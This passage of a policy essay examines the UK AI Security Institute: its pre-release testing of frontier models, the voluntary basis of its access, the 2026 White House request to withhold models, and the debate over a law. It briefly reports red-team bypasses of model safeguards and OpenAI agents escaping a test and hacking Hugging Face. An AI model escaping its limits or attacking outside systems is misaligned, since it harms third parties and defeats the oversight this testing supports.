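Legal authority may matter more for AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* named as one of the new team's subjects. Making or possessing such images is a crime in Britain, so someone who tests whether a model will produce them needs legal protection. Only Parliament can grant that protection, though it could grant it to a charity as well as to the institute.

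In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. It covered cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, topics that closely matched the new priorities. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50%. Safeguards had improved too. The institute's red team had needed only minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later-generation model. The team could still get past the protections on every system it tested.

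The report made no policy recommendations. The UK government's *Frontier AI trends report factsheet* (2025) described it as shared evidence for government, industry and researchers. A charity could have run many of the tests, but the report's value lies in following models from rival companies over several years. That takes steady funding and a tester all the companies will accept. A state can provide both, and so could a well-funded charity if the companies trusted it.

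### A larger role in AI assurance

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute do more beyond pre-deployment testing and concentrate on work where it adds "unique value". They warned against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. The institute already funds research, so following this advice would mean giving up or handing over some of its current work.

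Their first proposal was to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check whether AI systems are safe and work as their makers claim. The government had already set out plans to develop the industry in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), and calculated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted Inspect to become the industry's standard software. They also thought the institute should help write the requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, such as power networks. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, could then certify the firms that met them.

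Writing those requirements fits quite well with a focus on work only the state can do. It calls for knowledge of threats to infrastructure, and the government can insist on the requirements when it buys testing. A stronger industry could also take over routine evaluations and free the institute's staff for tests that use secret information.

Helping firms enter the market is industrial policy, and a trade body or a business department could do much of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accepted that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate, but argued that no other public body was better placed. They may be right, since few others have the expertise, but the same engineers would have to both maintain software for the industry and build tests for the security agencies. Moving away from pre-deployment testing would also take staff from the work where secret knowledge is most useful.

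Cavanaugh and Camilleri also wanted the institute to lead research on subjects such as verifying what AI developers are doing and identifying and tracing AI agents. It would work with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the British government. They thought the institute could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers, the United States and China, but that is also true of a British university. A stronger reason is that the institute already works with other governments and the leading developers, and could bring them together to agree on methods.

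The two roles could also conflict. An institute that promotes British testing firms has an interest in their success, which would make it harder to say publicly that one had done a bad job. Leaving certification to the UK Accreditation Service would reduce the problem, as long as the institute did not also choose which firms to help.

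## Does being part of the state secure access to unreleased models?

Being part of the state has helped the institute get access to unreleased models but has not guaranteed it. No British law requires developers to share their models, so they give access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In September 2026 it became clear that another government could also interrupt this access.

### From promises to agreements

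In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Hogarth's team had barely begun hiring, so the quality of its tests can't have earned this promise. The companies made it to a prime minister, which suggests that the team was promised access because it was part of the state.

More companies joined in at Bletchley that November, when they and several governments agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took this to mean that developers would submit new models to the institute, according to wired-gov. But the agreement set no penalty for developers that failed to submit them.

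Hogarth reported the first pre-deployment tests in February 2024. According to Computer Weekly, the committee was still concerned that May by press reports that the institute could not get access to some models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that failed to submit its models. Ministers could have done this without a new law, and it might have embarrassed a company into cooperating.

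Access became more regular after that. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda formalised the relationships but did not give the institute a legal right of access to any model.

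In February 2025 the government told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies, and that the institute would test models wherever they came from, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Partnerships with American companies don't give it access to models developed elsewhere. The institute can download an open Chinese model after its release, but to test one earlier it would need the developer's agreement.

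### What a tester can ask for

The simplest kind of access is to an early version of the model, which the tester uses much as a customer would. But if the model refuses a dangerous request, the tester may not learn whether it could have answered. A version without safeguards solves that problem, and the institute had one for its Zero Energy tests. Testers can also ask how the developer trained the model, for example to learn whether the training data included questions like those in their tests.

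Evaluators outside government have received much of this too. METR, under its earlier name, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, when the taskforce did not yet exist. In 2025 OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's written reasoning and gave it some information about the model's training. Approved security users can get a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute may get more of each kind of access, or get it sooner, but none is reserved for states.

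*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and security researchers. The institute falls into the first two groups. Companies may welcome it as an evaluator, but to the American government it is also part of a foreign state.

### The missing Act of Parliament

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected that putting the institute on a statutory footing, through an Act of Parliament, would give developers long-term clarity about how to work with it. The government had told a Commons committee that it agreed the few organisations developing the most powerful models needed their own legislation and that it would consult on this shortly, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. Ministers were drafting a bill when the Tony Blair Institute published *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy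 for AI Right*.

By July 2025 ministers were repeating the promise less readily. When an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in October. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said the institute's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament.

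Regulating AI at the point of use means, for example, having a medical regulator check a tool that doctors want to use. This is sensible for most AI, but it doesn't help anyone examine a frontier model before people start using it.

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan, by then AI minister, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In December the institute still had no statutory footing.

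### The White House request

The day after Narayan's letter, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

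An American official told Politico that the White House made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The White House also claimed the first look "because they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to growing concern about the cybersecurity risks of powerful models.

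The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had already kept from the institute when Politico's story appeared. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a group of American organisations, and that it was working with the American government to widen access "as quickly as possible". So Anthropic withheld the model before the request became public, but it probably already knew what the White House wanted. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's order had prompted the restriction.

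It is less clear what happened to three other models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but relied on Politico and had no confirmation from either company. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so we don't know whether it held its models back.

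On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. American developers could now give the institute early access without falling out with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not oblige developers to share their models. The next day Narayan said that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

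Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption in access to Mythos 5.1 had begun earlier.

### Why did Washington change its mind?

The dispute can be read as showing that the institute's access depends on the goodwill of companies and of another state. The White House apparently only had to ask, and at least one company agreed. Britain had no law to invoke, and the reversal does not prevent the White House from asking again.

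A more encouraging reading is that the request was short-lived because the institute is valuable to the companies and to Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A developer would rather a tester found these than a criminal. The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who presumably had something to offer. Anthropic had also said it wanted to share Mythos 5.1 with more international partners.

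But the reversal may have been quick for other reasons. The White House had asked only to go first, so American agencies may have finished their reviews. It may also have been changing its policy more widely. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Neither the administration nor the two companies responded immediately when Reuters asked about the reversal.

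The first reading is better supported because it relies only on what happened, while the second assumes a motive that nobody has confirmed. Both could be true, since a tester can be useful and still lose access for a few weeks.

Being part of the British state also had both a drawback and an advantage. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the US administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. An American charity such as METR would have avoided this problem, while a British charity would have faced it without a minister to lobby the White House on its behalf.

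### Security plans, a letter and four principles

Narayan confirmed the return to testing on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London that was mostly about cybersecurity. Narayan said ministers would use frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems, a method that had already been used at internal events to find more than 400 software flaws. The institute would work with the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on containing AI agents that go wrong. The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations would identify and report serious incidents and near misses.

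Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the value of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. She also pointed out that breaches by AI agents had become known months afterwards. Even with prompt reporting, the government learns of a failure only after it has happened, whereas a test before release might prevent it. The plans Muncaster described did not include a right for the institute to see a model.

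On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

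If they are right, testing a model shortly before its release may be too late. A company could spend months using a model to build its successor before selling either. To examine that, the institute would need to see how the company uses its models internally, and a copy of the finished product would not be enough.

Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, on 30 November. He then set out four principles, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*:

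1. People should be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI should do good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle matters most for access. Burnham said that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which would let them watch a model in use long before its release. The government's own summary, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), omits this detail. It offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and says that the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. It also cites £500 million in the Budget for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier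 AI and protecting public services.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of METR's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but people who support intervention in general may still be reluctant to let inspectors into their own offices.

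### Would a law secure access?

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had already decided that voluntary cooperation was not enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the institute's work but identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal powers to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to stop a release. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that a company would act when its own safety assessment differed from a public one. It thought that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

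The European Commission already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

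| | AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the developer | The AI Act |
| If the developer refuses | No legal remedy | Fines and limits on sales |
| Models before release | Yes, if the developer agrees | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far the Commission could insist on seeing an unreleased model. The Commission has a stronger right of access, but the institute may get access earlier through its agreements.

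On 6 December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He argued that it would be "counterproductive" if regulation made Britain lose access to frontier models. He also said that no single country could solve the problem with a law, because the most advanced models came first from the United States and later from China (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

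He has a point that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, as Byrne's committee itself accepted. But Britain can set conditions for selling models there, as it does for other imports. Whether companies would leave over a testing requirement depends on how burdensome it is, and letting a government team test a model is much less of a burden than slowing its development. The EU will provide some evidence, although companies may put up with more to stay in a market several times the size of Britain's.

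Compulsion might also make companies less helpful. A company that is legally compelled to give access may hand over only what the law requires, after its lawyers have checked it. At present the institute can ask for a version of a model without safeguards, talk to the engineers who made it and help them fix the problems it finds. Those engineers would have reason to be more guarded if a bad result could lead to a ban. This is a real drawback, but drug companies have to give regulators their trial data and still seek the regulators' advice.

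Parliament could reduce that drawback by separating testing from regulation. The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute itself to become the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards. If another body instead held the power to demand a model or stop its release, the institute could remain a technical partner, and companies would have less reason to treat its staff as enforcers. Companies would still know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator.

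A British law would give the institute less protection against the White House. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule for models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to share, the company would probably obey its own government and keep the model out of Britain. An Act could protect the institute if a developer lost interest in cooperating, but only an agreement with the United States could protect it against another White House request.
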